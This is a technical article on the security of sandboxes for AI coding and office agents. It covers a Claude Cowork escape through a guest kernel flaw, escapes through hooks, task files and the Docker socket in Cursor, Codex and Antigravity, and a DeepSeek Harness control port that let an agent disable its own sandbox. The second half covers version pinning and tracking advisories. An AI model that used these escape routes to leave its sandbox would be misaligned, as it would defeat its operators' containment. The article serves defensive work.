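Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, and it reads and edits files in a folder the user connects. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, the company chose a full virtual machine because non-programmers cannot be expected to judge shell commands in permission prompts. The virtual machine had its own Linux kernel. Cowork mounted the selected folder and a settings folder in it, and "nothing else on the host is visible".

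In July 2026 researchers at Accomplish AI described the Mac version differently, telling The Hacker News that Cowork shared the Mac's entire file system with the virtual machine, with write permission. The full file system was visible only to the root account inside the virtual machine. Cowork ran the agent's commands under an unprivileged account, where only the connected folders were visible in normal use. That may explain why Anthropic described the rest of the disk as invisible.

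The researchers gained root in the guest through CVE-2026-46331, a memory flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that manages network traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* gives its severity score as nearly eight. The researchers could then read and write files across the Mac with the logged-in user's rights, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, without triggering a permission prompt. They estimated that about 500,000 people were running Cowork locally on Macs.

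The host's files were already in the guest, and only the guest kernel's distinction between root and other accounts kept the agent away from them. Containerd's threat model warns about this arrangement. The attacker had no need to get past Apple's virtualization software, and nothing in this account involves a fault in it. Cowork's virtual machine protected files roughly as well as a container would, since one flaw in a Linux kernel was enough to expose them.

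Users also had no obvious way to fix it. Anthropic supplied the virtual machine, so updating macOS would not have changed the guest kernel.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix, according to The Hacker News. New sessions run in Anthropic's cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but the timing suggests that Anthropic had other reasons for the change. It was part of an early July update that also brought Cowork to phones and browsers (TechRadar, *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*), and the researchers did not publish until 23 July. Felix Rieseberg, an Anthropic employee quoted by Willison (2026) in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, mentions complaints about disk space, battery life and speed, and about work stopping when the user closed the laptop. Rieseberg also says the older version mapped in only the data that the user had added to the session. This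 is hard to reconcile with Accomplish AI's findings, unless he means what the agent's own account could see.

People who run Cowork locally remained exposed after the change, according to The Hacker News. Their number should be falling, because Anthropic's new app has no local option, although the company's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* describes a setting for switching between cloud and local execution. In the cloud design, the desktop app fetches a file from the user's computer when the virtual machine needs one. This removes the shared disk, but protecting the rest of the computer then depends on the app's own check on which files to hand over.

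Oren Yomtov, who led the research at Accomplish AI, argues that faster patching would not solve the problem and describes the design as "structurally one bug behind". He says the kernel's traffic-control code has regularly produced this kind of flaw, and an ordinary user can often reach it. At any moment there is probably another such flaw that either has not been fixed or has a fix that has not reached the image in use.

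His argument is persuasive for this particular design, and the kernel's long list of published flaws gives it some support, although most of them would not give an attacker root access. But it is not an argument against patching in general, because patching a guest protects its user from attackers who can only copy published exploits, leaving only those who have newer ones.

The researchers' proposed repairs differ in how much they depend on the kernel. Some reduce the kernel code the agent can reach, for example by disabling user namespaces for ordinary accounts, tightening the system-call filter and preventing the kernel from loading extra modules on demand. These make the guest kernel harder to break but still rely on it as the boundary. Sharing only the connected folders is more effective, because an attacker who becomes root in the guest then gains nothing new to read. Sharing the whole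 disk read-only, which the researchers offer as a fallback, would stop the agent from altering files but would still expose every key on the machine.

### Two more reports about Cowork

Anthropic disputes another finding, by the security company Armadin, about Cowork on Windows. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Armadin could run commands as root inside the sandbox and remove the network restrictions meant to contain them. Armadin reported this on 20 March. Anthropic replied four days later that it did not qualify as a vulnerability, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

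Anthropic has a fair point, because Armadin's attacker starts outside the sandbox. The finding still matters to a company that relies on the sandbox's network restrictions to limit or monitor what other malware does. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we contain Claude across products* that security software on the host cannot see inside Cowork's virtual machine, so an intruder who enters it becomes harder to notice.

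A flaw in Cowork on the Mac received a CVE identifier despite a similar precondition. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7574*, Cowork checked only that its virtual machine image was present and had the right version marker before starting it. Someone who could already run code as the Mac's user could alter the image, and Cowork would then start the altered copy every time, with access to the folders that the host shared. Researchers confirmed the flaw in versions 1.1348.0 to 1.2278.0. Checking the image's digest before each start would have revealed the alteration.

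### Files that the host later runs

Coding agents have a different problem from Cowork, which exposed the host's files to the agent. Programs on the host read files the agent has written and act on them. These tools usually let the agent write anywhere in the project folder and nowhere else, but developers' software treats many project files as instructions. An editor looks in the project for the Python interpreter to use, for tasks to run when the folder opens, and for hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain events. This convention dates from when people normally wrote those files.

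*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven findings by the security company Pillar in four tools: Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent; Codex, OpenAI's coding agent; and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most cases, the agent stayed within its permissions and a program outside the sandbox completed the escape.

| Tool | What happened outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
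|---|---|---|
| Cursor | the Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent had altered | fixed |
| Cursor | the Git extension ran a helper program named in settings that the agent had written | fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | the editor ran hooks from a settings file in the project | fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Codex CLI | a command approved by name ran with arguments that gave it side effects | fixed in 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity bug |
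| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Docker's background service carried out the agent's requests | fixed |
| Antigravity | the editor ran a task file that the agent had written | accepted as valid, rated lower |
| Antigravity | macOS features that the sandbox left open started programs outside it | accepted as valid, rated lower |

The three findings that concern Cursor alone show how hard it is to protect such files by listing them. Cursor's rules for the folder where Git, the standard version-control program, keeps its settings relied on the folder's usual name, .git, but Git accepts other names. The hooks came from .claude, the folder where Claude Code keeps its configuration, but Cursor read them too. A vendor that protects only its own product's settings files can therefore miss other files whose settings the product also applies.

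Codex CLI had a similar flaw in how it checked commands. It let the agent run `git show` without asking the user, since that command normally just displays a past change. Certain arguments make it do more, but Codex checked only the command's name. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a policy has to consider the whole command, including its arguments, the folder it runs in and the settings it will read. That standard is hard to meet, because Git alone has many options and a new release can add more.

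In the Docker finding, the agents in all three tools could reach the local socket that controls Docker's service, which runs outside the sandbox with high privileges. Code that could not access the host's files directly could do so through Docker, and the agent did not need to write any file itself. containerd's control socket is dangerous for the same reason.

One of the Antigravity findings concerns its rules for Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. The profile allowed everything except what it listed, so whoever wrote it had to know every macOS feature that could start a program outside the sandbox. A profile that blocks everything except what it lists will break some legitimate work at first, but a forgotten entry then causes an error message instead of an escape.

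Google classed both Antigravity findings as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their rating because they are difficult to exploit. For the Seatbelt profile, it explained that an attacker would have to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a repository containing planted instructions. Cohen and colleagues report no fixed version for either vulnerability.

Google's reasoning is weaker for agents than for ordinary software, because developers open other people's repositories every day and an agent reads them closely. Consent is also a poor barrier when people give it out of habit. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of its permission prompts. Prompts to trust a whole folder are rarer and may get more attention, and a successful attack still needs the model to follow the planted instructions. Google is therefore right that several things have to go wrong,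 but a sandbox is meant to limit the damage when they do.

Pillar sells software that monitors what happens to the files an agent writes, so it has an interest in presenting this as the central problem. The findings do not rest on its word alone, since the vendors fixed five and accepted the other two. Its claim that thousands more will follow is a guess, but many more flaws are possible, because an editor may have dozens of extensions, and most of their developers never expected an agent to write the files the extensions read.

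Pinning the newest gVisor or Firecracker would not have protected an operator against these flaws if the editor on the host still opened the agent's project folder. The relevant versions are those of the coding tool and its extensions. The fixes were also easy to overlook. When Pillar published, two of the five still lacked a CVE, and Cohen and colleagues list a single advisory for the Docker finding, although it affected three products. Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude Code's network filter without announcing the fix.

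An operator can get some protection without waiting for vendors by keeping Docker's socket out of the agent's reach and running the editor's extensions inside the agent's virtual machine. A poisoned file then runs in that machine rather than on the host. Cohen and colleagues also recommend that tools require approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that triggers automatic execution, and record whether a user, a repository or an agent produced each file. Moving the extensions seems more dependable than requiring approval, because nobody has to recognise the dangerous file. The protection from moving them ends when a developer copies the finished project back and opens it in an editor on the host.

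### The same weakness in Claude Code

Claude Code runs commands in a sandbox, while another part of the program works outside it. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code*, a copy of the project's advisory, reports that a sandboxed command could create a symbolic link in the project that pointed elsewhere on the machine. If Claude Code later wrote to a path that included the link, its unsandboxed process followed the link and wrote the file to its target. The procfs flaws in runc have the same cause.

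Vulners' *CVE-2026-25725 Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* describes a flaw in Claude Code's Linux sandbox, which was supposed to protect the project's settings file but failed to do so if the file did not exist at startup. The folder around it was writable, so sandboxed code could create the file, and its settings would persist into later sessions. Version 2.1.2 fixes the flaw.

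Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers sent Anthropic three reports of Claude Code acting on a project's contents before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository to review a change, and the repository's settings file defined a hook. Claude Code read the settings as it started, and the hook ran before the user was asked whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's configuration. Neither the sandbox nor the model's resistance to planted instructions could have stopped these attacks, because they happened before either was involved.

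Anthropic's engineers concluded in May that gVisor, the system-call filters and the virtualization software had been reliable in their products, and that the parts they had built themselves were the weakest. The flaw involving Cowork's shared disk, which became public two months later, fits that conclusion.

### DeepSeek Harness and the unlocked control port

DeepSeek Harness is an open-source coding agent from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Other programs can control it through an interface on a local network port. OX Security, whose researchers found the flaw, reports in *CVE-2026-82533* that this interface had no authentication. To decide whether to trust a request, the program checked only the Host header, which states the address being contacted and which the sender can set to anything.

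A sandboxed agent could therefore turn off its own sandbox by sending a request to the program that enforced it. OX Security reports that this took one shell command, with default settings and no credentials. The flaw has a severity score of 9.4 and became public on 8 September 2026, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-82533* (2026). As in the Docker finding, the agent could reach a powerful local service, but here the service controlled the sandbox itself.

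VulnCheck's *DeepSeek Harness < 0.1.2-alpha.1 Authentication Bypass via Host Header Spoofing* attributes the flaw to checking the header instead of the connection's actual origin. Checking the origin would keep out other computers, but not necessarily the agent, whose commands run on the same machine and may look as local as the user's. Requiring a secret that is kept outside the sandbox, or giving the sandbox no network route to the port, is more reliable.

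Version 0.1.2-alpha.1 fixes the flaw. The word "alpha" marks it as a pre-release, a version published for testing. Many update tools skip pre-releases by default, so an operator who relies on such a tool should check that it has installed the fixed version.

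## How version pinning works and what happens when a pin is not moved

Pinning gives an operator time to test new releases and keeps out a release that an attacker has tampered with, but it also holds back fixes. On 21 May 2026, Arrakis, one of the products Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared, still installed an engine with two serious published flaws, although the engine's maintainers had fixed one of them three months earlier.

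### Four ways to pin a component

A version range accepts any release within stated limits, such as all 29.x releases of Docker. The installer normally picks the newest release that fits, so two machines set up a month apart can run different code.

An exact version pin identifies a single release. Arrakis's setup script, for instance, specifies version 44.0 of Cloud Hypervisor. The software stays the same until somebody edits the script or puts a different file behind the same version number. Claude Cowork's check of its virtual machine image could not detect such a replacement, because it covered only the version marker.

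A lockfile lists every package that goes into a program, including the packages that other packages need, with an exact version and usually a hash of each file. The installer hashes what it downloads and stops if the result doesn't match the listed hash. Ross's *cloud-hypervisor*, a change that updated a packaged copy of the engine from version 30.0 to 31.0, shows why the version number alone is not enough. One of the engine's dependencies comes from the main branch of a code repository, which changes whenever a developer adds to it. The lockfile ties this dependency to one commit (a recorded state of the code). The update replaced that commit with another, but the dependency's version number stayed at 0.1.0.

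An image digest covers every file in the image. At each download, the container software hashes the data it receives and rejects the image if the result differs from the digest in the configuration. A tag, by contrast, can point to different images over time. iximiuz Labs' *Tags lie, digests don't* explains that publishers routinely rebuild an image and reuse its tag, and that an attacker with access to the registry, the server that stores the images, can do the same. Some of the publisher's rebuilds replace a vulnerable library, so an operator who switches from tags to digests has to update the digest to get those fixes.

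| Form of pin | What can still change without the operator's decision |
|---|---|
| version range | any release within the range |
| exact version | the file behind the version number, and any dependencies that have no pin of their own |
| lockfile with hashes | anything outside the list, such as the operating system |
| image digest | anything outside the image, such as the isolation engine and the host's kernel |

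A digest identifies an image's contents but doesn't show who made them, which a digital signature can do. Hephaestus' *Agent image digest pinning* describes an application that uses both. Each release comes with a signed file that gives the image's digest, and a helper program verifies the signature during deployment. The application then won't start unless its configuration names the sandbox image by digest.

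Pinning protects against swapped images and untested changes, and it prevents a malicious release from being installed automatically. It does not protect against a flaw in the pinned version, because that version's digest still matches at every launch. If the operator happened to pin a malicious release, the pin keeps that in place too.

### Pins inside other pins

A sandbox product relies on an engine, a base image and often a guest kernel, each with its own version. Pinning the product may keep one component at an old version while another can still change.

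Podala Narasimha's example configuration for Kubernetes specifies the sandbox image by digest but names the engine as "gvisor", without a version. Kubernetes therefore uses whatever version is installed on the machine where the sandbox starts. The same configuration can run a patched engine on one machine and a flawed one on another, even though the image is identical.

Guest kernels can fall behind in the same way. Andronchik and Lokhmakov queried the kernel version inside each sandbox and got 6.12.8 from Arrakis and 6.12.68 from microsandbox. If both follow Linux's usual numbering, Arrakis had a guest kernel 60 maintenance releases behind microsandbox's, as well as an old engine. Some developers add fixes to a kernel without changing the number, so the gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that a particular flaw is present. The query returned 4.19.0 in gVisor, but the Sentry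 supplies that string and no Linux kernel of that version is running, so a scanner that looks up flaws by kernel version would give meaningless results.

Saved sandboxes can also keep an old engine in use. ulziibay-kernel (2026) proposed changing a service built on Cloud Hypervisor to include two versions of the engine, 49.0 and 51.1. A setting selects the version for new instances and stays at 49.0 by default. An instance on standby resumes with whichever version it used before. This avoids breaking saved work, but changing the setting does not upgrade saved instances. An operator would have to replace them before treating a flaw in the older engine as fixed.

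### NemoClaw's pinned image

NemoClaw is NVIDIA's software for running agents such as OpenClaw in a sandbox. It depends on OpenShell, a separate runtime that enforces the network rules and other restrictions. A file called the blueprint describes the sandbox, and a NemoClaw plugin reads it at each launch.

NVIDIA's *How can I guarantee the container image running my AI agent hasn't...*, from June 2026, explains that the blueprint names the sandbox image by its SHA-256 digest. An automated test blocks any proposed change that would bring back a movable tag. At every launch, the plugin verifies the blueprint's own digest and checks that the installed OpenShell version is within the range the blueprint supports. If a check fails, the launch stops before NemoClaw creates any part of the sandbox, according to NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Version and Verify Security Configurations*.

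NVIDIA claims that this makes it impossible to replace the image silently. That is true if the attacker controls only the image registry, because a replaced image would no longer match the digest in the blueprint. But an attacker who could publish a blueprint could include the digest of a malicious image in it. Checking the blueprint's own digest would not help if the expected value came from the same compromised source. NVIDIA also releases blueprints on a separate schedule from the plugin, which finds the right one at launch. Unless the user has also fixed the blueprint's version, the pinned image could therefore change between two launches without any action on their part.

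The check on OpenShell is for compatibility, so a version with a known flaw passes if it falls within the supported range. A repaired version could fail if it were above the upper limit, and the operator would then need a new blueprint before installing the fix.

Most of NemoClaw's protection also comes from software outside the pinned image. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* attributes the network rules to OpenShell and the process limits to the container runtime. Landlock, a security feature of the host's Linux kernel, helps enforce the limits on file access. Pinning the image by its digest does not pin any of this software. In April 2026, ColinM-sys (2026) proposed replacing three movable tags in NemoClaw's Kubernetes configuration with digests, including the tag for an image that runs Docker inside a container. Until someone made that change, the software that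 starts the containers could be replaced while the sandbox image stayed the same.

The contents of the sandbox can change as well. According to NVIDIA's hardening instructions, NemoClaw builds the final image on the user's machine during setup and gives it a local tag. The published digest therefore presumably identifies the image that build starts from. Once the sandbox is running, the default settings let the agent install software from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages. NVIDIA warns that these packages may contain malicious code, so an agent can add a malicious package to a correctly pinned sandbox within minutes of launch. The package still has to get past the sandbox's boundary to harm the host, but it can immediately misuse whatever files and network access the agent has.

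OpenShell pins some programs while the sandbox runs. It hashes each program the first time that program uses the network, and it refuses later requests if the file has changed. This would catch an attacker who replaced Git with another program during a session, but not a program that was already malicious when OpenShell first hashed it.

### How to calculate the exposure window

The exposure window, from a flaw's disclosure until a deployment runs a fixed version, has two parts:

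exposure window = (fix release − disclosure) + (adoption − fix release)

The release date cancels out, so the total is the time from disclosure to adoption. Splitting it shows who was responsible for the delay. The time from disclosure to the fix depends on the maintainers, and the time from the fix to adoption depends on the operator and any product that selects the engine for the operator.

Maintainers cause little of the delay in the engines that Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied. Of the 24 flaws the two counted over the lifetimes of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, 23 had a fixed version on the day they were announced, and the other, in runc, took 26 days. An operator can therefore usually install the fix on the day a flaw is announced. The figures do not measure how quickly maintainers repair code, because maintainers usually keep a flaw private until the fix is ready.

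gVisor's habit of releasing fixes before publishing the flaws makes the maintainers' part of the sum negative. The fix for CVE-2025-2713, for example, came out 370 days before the flaw became public. An operator who installed that release within 30 days had the fix 340 days before disclosure and so had no exposure window at all. An operator who took 400 days to move the pin had a window of 30 days.

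A window of zero does not guarantee safety, as enclave-vm's run of escapes showed. gVisor's early fixes also carry a risk because its code is public, and an attacker who studies the changes could recognise a fix long before Google announces the flaw.

### Old pins in the comparative study

Arrakis pinned Cloud Hypervisor 44.0 on 4 February 2025 and had not moved the pin when Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked 471 days later, on 21 May 2026. Cloud Hypervisor had 12 releases in that time, and security fixes came out on two dates.

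| Flaw | Disclosure and fix | Maintainers' delay | Adoption delay by 21 May 2026 | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-27211 (exposes host data) | 20 February 2026 | 0 days | at least 90 days | at least 90 days |
| CVE-2026-45782 (possible escape) | 14 May 2026 | 0 days | at least 7 days | at least 7 days |

Arrakis was exposed for less time than its pin had been in place, because neither flaw was public for the first 381 days. An operator who pinned version 49.0 much later would have faced the same exposure windows, since that version also predates both fixes. A pin's age is still a useful warning, because nobody seems to be responsible for moving a pin that has stayed in place through 12 releases. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found the version number written directly into a setup script, with no automatic process for updating it.

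AUR's *Package Details* (2019), a frequently revised entry in a software collection for Arch Linux, listed a newer Cloud Hypervisor release, version 53.0, by 13 July 2026. It is unclear whether Arrakis has changed its pin. If it has not, the two exposure windows had grown to 229 and 146 days by 7 October.

gVisor has no such intermediate product in this comparison. An operator who follows its releases directly gets each new version as Google publishes it, which is why Andronchik and Lokhmakov count its adoption delay as zero. That is a property of the release channel, and an operator who pins a gVisor version gives it up. Following the channel without a pin has the opposite risk, because a faulty or malicious release would also arrive at once.

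Daytona's result depends on how the operator installs Docker, even when the Daytona version is the same. Its documentation directs operators to Docker's own packages, which include a copy of runc. Docker 29.0.0 contains runc 1.3.3, which has the fixes for the three procfs flaws of November 2025, and Docker 29.5.2 contains runc 1.3.5. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore rated the default installation as current, but it stays current only if the operator keeps Docker up to date. An operator who installs Docker from the Ubuntu 24.04 archive instead gets a runc package that still has all three flaws, because Ubuntu considered the fixes too intrusive to adapt. That package may never get the fixes, so the operator remains exposed until they get runc from somewhere else.

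The age of E2B's pin is uncertain. Andronchik and Lokhmakov date the default for self-hosted E2B to April 2025, but that date is wrong because the default is a build of Firecracker 1.14.1, which did not exist then. Firecracker 1.14.0 came out in December 2025, and AWS listed 1.14.1 as a fixed version in January 2026. E2B's *fc-versions* (2025), the project that builds these engine files, dates only from 7 December 2025. The study's finding about the version is still useful, because on 21 May 2026, 44 days after the fix for CVE-2026-5747, the default was still a version without that fix.

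E2B also published newer builds on 13 and 18 May, both numbered 1.14.1. The later build fixed a bug in saving and restoring sandboxes, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no sign of the security fix in either build. An operator who went by the build date could have mistaken the engine for a current version. Firecracker had reached 1.16.0 by 4 June, and it is unclear whether E2B's default has changed since.

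An older engine can lack a flaw that a newer one has. *Move memfile dirty tracking to Firecracker* (ValentaTomas, 2026) mentions adapting a change to E2B's versions of Firecracker 1.12 and 1.10, which suggests that E2B still used them in February 2026. CVE-2026-5747 does not affect those versions because it first appeared in 1.13.0, but they do have the flaw in Firecracker's jailer, unless E2B fixed it separately. Version 1.14.1 fixes the jailer flaw but contains CVE-2026-5747. An operator therefore has to check the exact version against each flaw's list of affected versions.

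The strength of an engine's boundary is also a poor guide to how up to date a product keeps the engine. Daytona's shared-kernel container is the weakest kind of boundary in the study, but its default installation had every recent fix for runc. Arrakis runs code in a microVM, which is a stronger boundary, but its engine had two known flaws. An attacker with a working exploit for the second flaw might have found Arrakis easier to attack than Daytona.

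### Whether to wait before adopting a release

Some operators wait a set number of days before adopting any new release. If an attacker takes over a publisher's account and uploads a malicious version, and somebody discovers it within a week, operators who wait two weeks never install it. A pin alone does not protect against this, because an operator who moves the pin on release day installs the malicious version.

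The main objection to waiting is that it also delays fixes. When maintainers publish a flaw and its fix on the same day, a 14-day wait creates an exposure window of at least 14 days. That would still have been a large improvement for Arrakis, whose window for CVE-2026-27211 was at least 90 days, but it would have exposed an operator who could have upgraded immediately to two weeks of unnecessary risk.

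Another objection to waiting is that if everyone did it, a malicious release would be discovered later. This is less serious for popular software, because researchers and automated scanners can examine a release without using it in production. It matters more for an engine such as libkrun, which few outsiders appear to study, because a two-week wait achieves little if nobody examines the release in that time.

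The choice can be expressed as a comparison for a wait of *N* days:

- benefit = malicious releases per year × share discovered within *N* days × damage from installing one
- cost = security fixes per year × share of flaws attacked within *N* days of disclosure × damage from one attack

The benefit and the risk of waiting to adopt a release both rise as the wait gets longer. The benefit levels off once people have found most of the malicious releases they will ever find, while the risk keeps rising as more attackers develop working exploits. The best wait differs between components. Anyone can publish a package on npm, so waiting makes more sense for the packages an agent installs than for an engine released by a few known maintainers. A flaw in the engine can also expose the host, which makes a delayed fix more dangerous.

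Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how long fixes took to reach each product, and their results show that a neglected pin lengthens exposure. They did not measure whether anyone attacked the unpatched versions, and they did not study malicious releases. Their figures therefore do not settle the dispute over whether operators who pin suffer fewer break-ins than operators who always run the newest version, which would require comparing actual incidents in both groups. The UK AI Security Institute found that language models can exploit known weaknesses in container sandboxes. This is a reason to expect faster attacks after disclosure, which would make it riskier to delay updates.

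A staged rollout can provide some of the benefit with less delay. According to E2B's instructions for its developers, they first give a new build of Firecracker to a subset of users, then extend it to everyone, and change the default version in the public code only after the build has proved stable. Use by the early group can reveal problems that E2B would not find by leaving the release unused for two weeks. Because the default changes last, people who host E2B themselves and rely on it can receive a security fix later than E2B's own customers. A staged rollout is also better for finding faults than tampering, because the early group is exposed to any malicious release.

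### Why a security fix needs its own rule

Exempting security fixes from the waiting period removes most of the downside of waiting. A routine update does not make the old version any less safe, but the old version becomes more dangerous once maintainers disclose a flaw, because attackers can use the notice and the corrected code to locate it.

Judging by Cloud Hypervisor's releases, such an exemption would disturb an ordinary update schedule very little. Of the 12 releases that Arrakis missed, four introduced the two security fixes, with two releases on each of two dates. An operator could have waited two weeks before adopting any of the other eight without being exposed to either flaw for longer.

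An attacker could abuse the exemption by presenting a malicious release as an urgent fix. The operator should therefore use the exemption only when the maintainers' advisory names the release as the fixed version, and should still verify the digest or signature. An attacker who has taken over the project's entire account might also forge the advisory. Confirmation from someone outside the project, such as a Linux distributor or the researcher who found the flaw, gives some protection against this and may take hours rather than weeks.

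The operator can also choose the fixed release that changes least. Firecracker fixed CVE-2026-5747 in both the 1.14 and 1.15 series, so an operator on 1.14.1 did not have to change series. Cloud Hypervisor also fixed CVE-2026-45782 in more than one series, but this was little help to anyone still on 44.0, because even the older fixed release, 51.2, was seven major versions away. Even between 49.0 and 51.1, ulziibay-kernel's proposal had to deal with a change that caused disk errors. Regular upgrades keep an emergency upgrade small, even if none of them fixes a known flaw.

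New releases also include security fixes that nobody has labelled as such. Firecracker's notes for version 1.14.4 list a correction to the order in which a guest may configure virtual devices. This is probably part of the fix for CVE-2026-5747, but an operator skimming the notes could mistake it for routine maintenance. gVisor's fixes are even harder to recognise, because the developers may not publish the flaw for another year. An operator who treats every unlabelled release as optional would not install such fixes until the flaws were disclosed.

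The remedy is to set a maximum age for the pin as well as a minimum age for routine releases. For the four gVisor flaws published since 2023, the shortest gap between fix and disclosure was 165 days. An operator who moved to the newest release every 150 days would have had all four fixes before the flaws became public. With a 14-day wait before adopting each release, the longest possible delay would have been 164 days, one day less than the shortest gap. Four flaws are too few to set a schedule for every engine, and a shorter interval would better allow for a flaw that Google publishes sooner after the fix.

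## Tracking security advisories for every pinned component

Letting security fixes skip the waiting period helps only operators who hear about those fixes. Keeping track of fixes is harder for a sandbox than for a single program, because a sandbox's parts come from different projects. Each project announces flaws in its own place and at its own time, and some flaws are never announced.

An operator can make the work routine with six steps:

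1. List every component with the exact version that is running.
2. Assign each component the channel where its developers announce flaws.
3. Match new advisories against the list.
4. Decide whether an attacker could reach the flaw in this configuration.
5. Set a deadline for the fix, or for a workaround if no fix exists.
6. Record the decision and the facts behind it.

### What belongs on the list

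The versions should come from the machines, since a configuration file may name an engine without its version. The list should also cover software bundled inside other software. The containerd guidelines for operators mention the shim, a small program that sits between containerd and runc, and plugins, which run with containerd's own privileges. A coding tool can also contain a sandbox library that its users have never heard of, and such a library mattered in the case of Claude Code.

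Each entry should also state where the copy came from. On 10 May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov wrongly concluded that the fixes for the November 2025 flaws would never reach Daytona's users, because they assumed that those users get runc from Ubuntu's archive. They corrected this after reading Daytona's installation instructions, and made checking the installation path a fixed step in their method.

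Ubuntu distributes runc both as an ordinary package and as a snap, a self-contained package format. For Ubuntu 24.04, it fixed the three November flaws in the snap but marked them "Ignored" in the ordinary package. "Ignored" means that Ubuntu decided not to adapt the fix, but it is easy to misread as a judgement that the flaw is harmless. Neither form had a fix for an older flaw, CVE-2024-45310, more than 625 days after its disclosure. An inventory entry that gives only "runc, Ubuntu 24.04" does not show which status applies.

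### Why one database is not enough

Andronchik and Lokhmakov first chose OSV as their main source because it covers so many projects, but their searches for Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor, gVisor and libkrun returned nothing. That was correct for libkrun, which has no published flaws. The other three had seven between them in the preceding 24 months, which an operator relying on those searches would have missed.

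Google issues gVisor's CVEs itself, and they do not reach OSV's feed for Go packages. runc's advisories do reach that feed, and OSV worked better for runc than the alternatives. It found an advisory without a CVE that a keyword search of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had missed. Andronchik and Lokhmakov now choose the main source for each engine separately.

| Component | Where to look first | Main gap |
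|---|---|---|
| runc | the project's advisories on GitHub, and OSV | a distributor's copy may lack the fix |
| Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor | each project's advisories on GitHub, and the NVD | OSV searches by name found nothing |
| gVisor | the project's releases, and a keyword search of the NVD | advisories can come more than a year after the fix |
| Linux kernel | the distributor's kernel updates, and the kernel's own CVE mailing list | too many flaws to assess one by one |
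| coding tools | the vendor's advisories and release notes, and the repositories of the libraries inside | vendors fix some flaws without a notice |

containerd's maintainers recommend two subscriptions for both containerd and runc. Watching the project's repository brings a notification when an advisory appears, and a separate feed announces every new release. The second is useful even when no advisory exists, because it shows that the pinned version has fallen behind.

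The kernel needs different treatment because an average of nearly five kernel flaws are published each day. An operator can install the distributor's kernel updates on a fixed schedule and review individually only the flaws that attackers are already exploiting or that sandboxed code can reach.

Matching can fail even when the database holds the right record. OSV's entry for CVE-2026-22686, the first of the three enclave-vm escapes, identifies the affected software by its Git repository rather than its npm name, so a search by package name could miss the flaw. The entry's list of affected versions mixes enclave-vm with two other packages from the same repository, ast-guard and vectoriadb. A search by repository could therefore flag ast-guard, although the description mentions a flaw only in enclave-vm. Somebody has to read the description before acting on a match or trusting an empty result.

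Severity scores can also differ between official sources. CVE-2026-27211, the flaw that let a guest read host data through Cloud Hypervisor, has a score of 7.2 in GitHub's advisory database and 9.1 in the official record at CVE.org, although GitHub supplied both. The two assessments differ only in whether they describe the attack as local or as coming over a network. Andronchik and Lokhmakov settle such conflicts by using the CVE.org score, which is at least consistent.

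That field matters less for an agent sandbox than the two-point difference suggests. The attacking code runs in the guest, which sounds local, but a stranger may be able to get it there by planting text for the agent to read. An operator who immediately fixed only flaws scored above 9 would have treated CVE-2026-27211 as urgent or routine depending on which site's score their scanner used.

### Advisories that come with, after or before the fix

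Andronchik and Lokhmakov classify projects by whether the advisory or the fix comes first. The two patterns have very different results for an operator who upgrades only when an advisory appears.

runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor nearly always publish the advisory and the fixed version together. Upgrading on the advisory works well here, provided that the operator is quick, because attackers learn about the flaw on the same day.

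gVisor's fixes come before its advisories. The table shows how long before for the four flaws published since 2023, with the developers' own titles for the changes that fixed them.

| Flaw | Title of the change | First release with the fix | Days until the flaw became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10026 | "netstack: cryptographically secure RNG" | 30 October 2023 | 458 |
| CVE-2024-10603 | "Randomize TCP source port" | 12 November 2023 | 445 |
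| CVE-2023-7258 | "Check mounts marked as unmounted before propagating" | 2 December 2023 | 165 |
| CVE-2025-2713 | "Apply image's file capabilities" | 23 March 2024 | 370 |

Only the first title suggests a security problem, so most operators would not have learned from the release notes that they needed these versions. Suppose an operator installed gVisor just before the October 2023 release and then waited for advisories. The first, for CVE-2023-7258, came in mid-May 2024, after the operator had gone 198 days without the earliest fix. The newest release at that point contained all four fixes, but the oldest release that fixed CVE-2023-7258 lacked the fix for CVE-2025-2713, which was not published for another ten months. When a project fixes flaws before announcing them, the smallest upgrade that addresses an advisory can therefore leave out fixes that have not been announced yet.

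gVisor's habit may be common elsewhere. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite a study of 312 flaws in Java software in which the fix came first in about 86 per cent of cases, although that study's authors warn against applying the figure outside Java.

None of the recent engine flaws in the comparison was published before a fix existed. The nearest case was an older runc flaw, CVE-2023-27561, which reopened a publicly known hole and took 26 days to fix. Terrarium's users, however, did face a published sandbox flaw with no fix. An operator in that position has no fixed version to upgrade to, but can replace the component or put a second boundary around it, and may be able to switch off the affected feature. The first warning may also be a researcher's blog post, which a database could take days to pick up.

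### Two flaws in Claude Code's network filter

The proxy that checks Claude Code's sandbox traffic against the user's allowlist comes from a separate library, sandbox-runtime. Anthropic fixed two flaws that let traffic past the allowlist but published no advisory for Claude Code itself in either case.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | the network sandbox becomes generally available |
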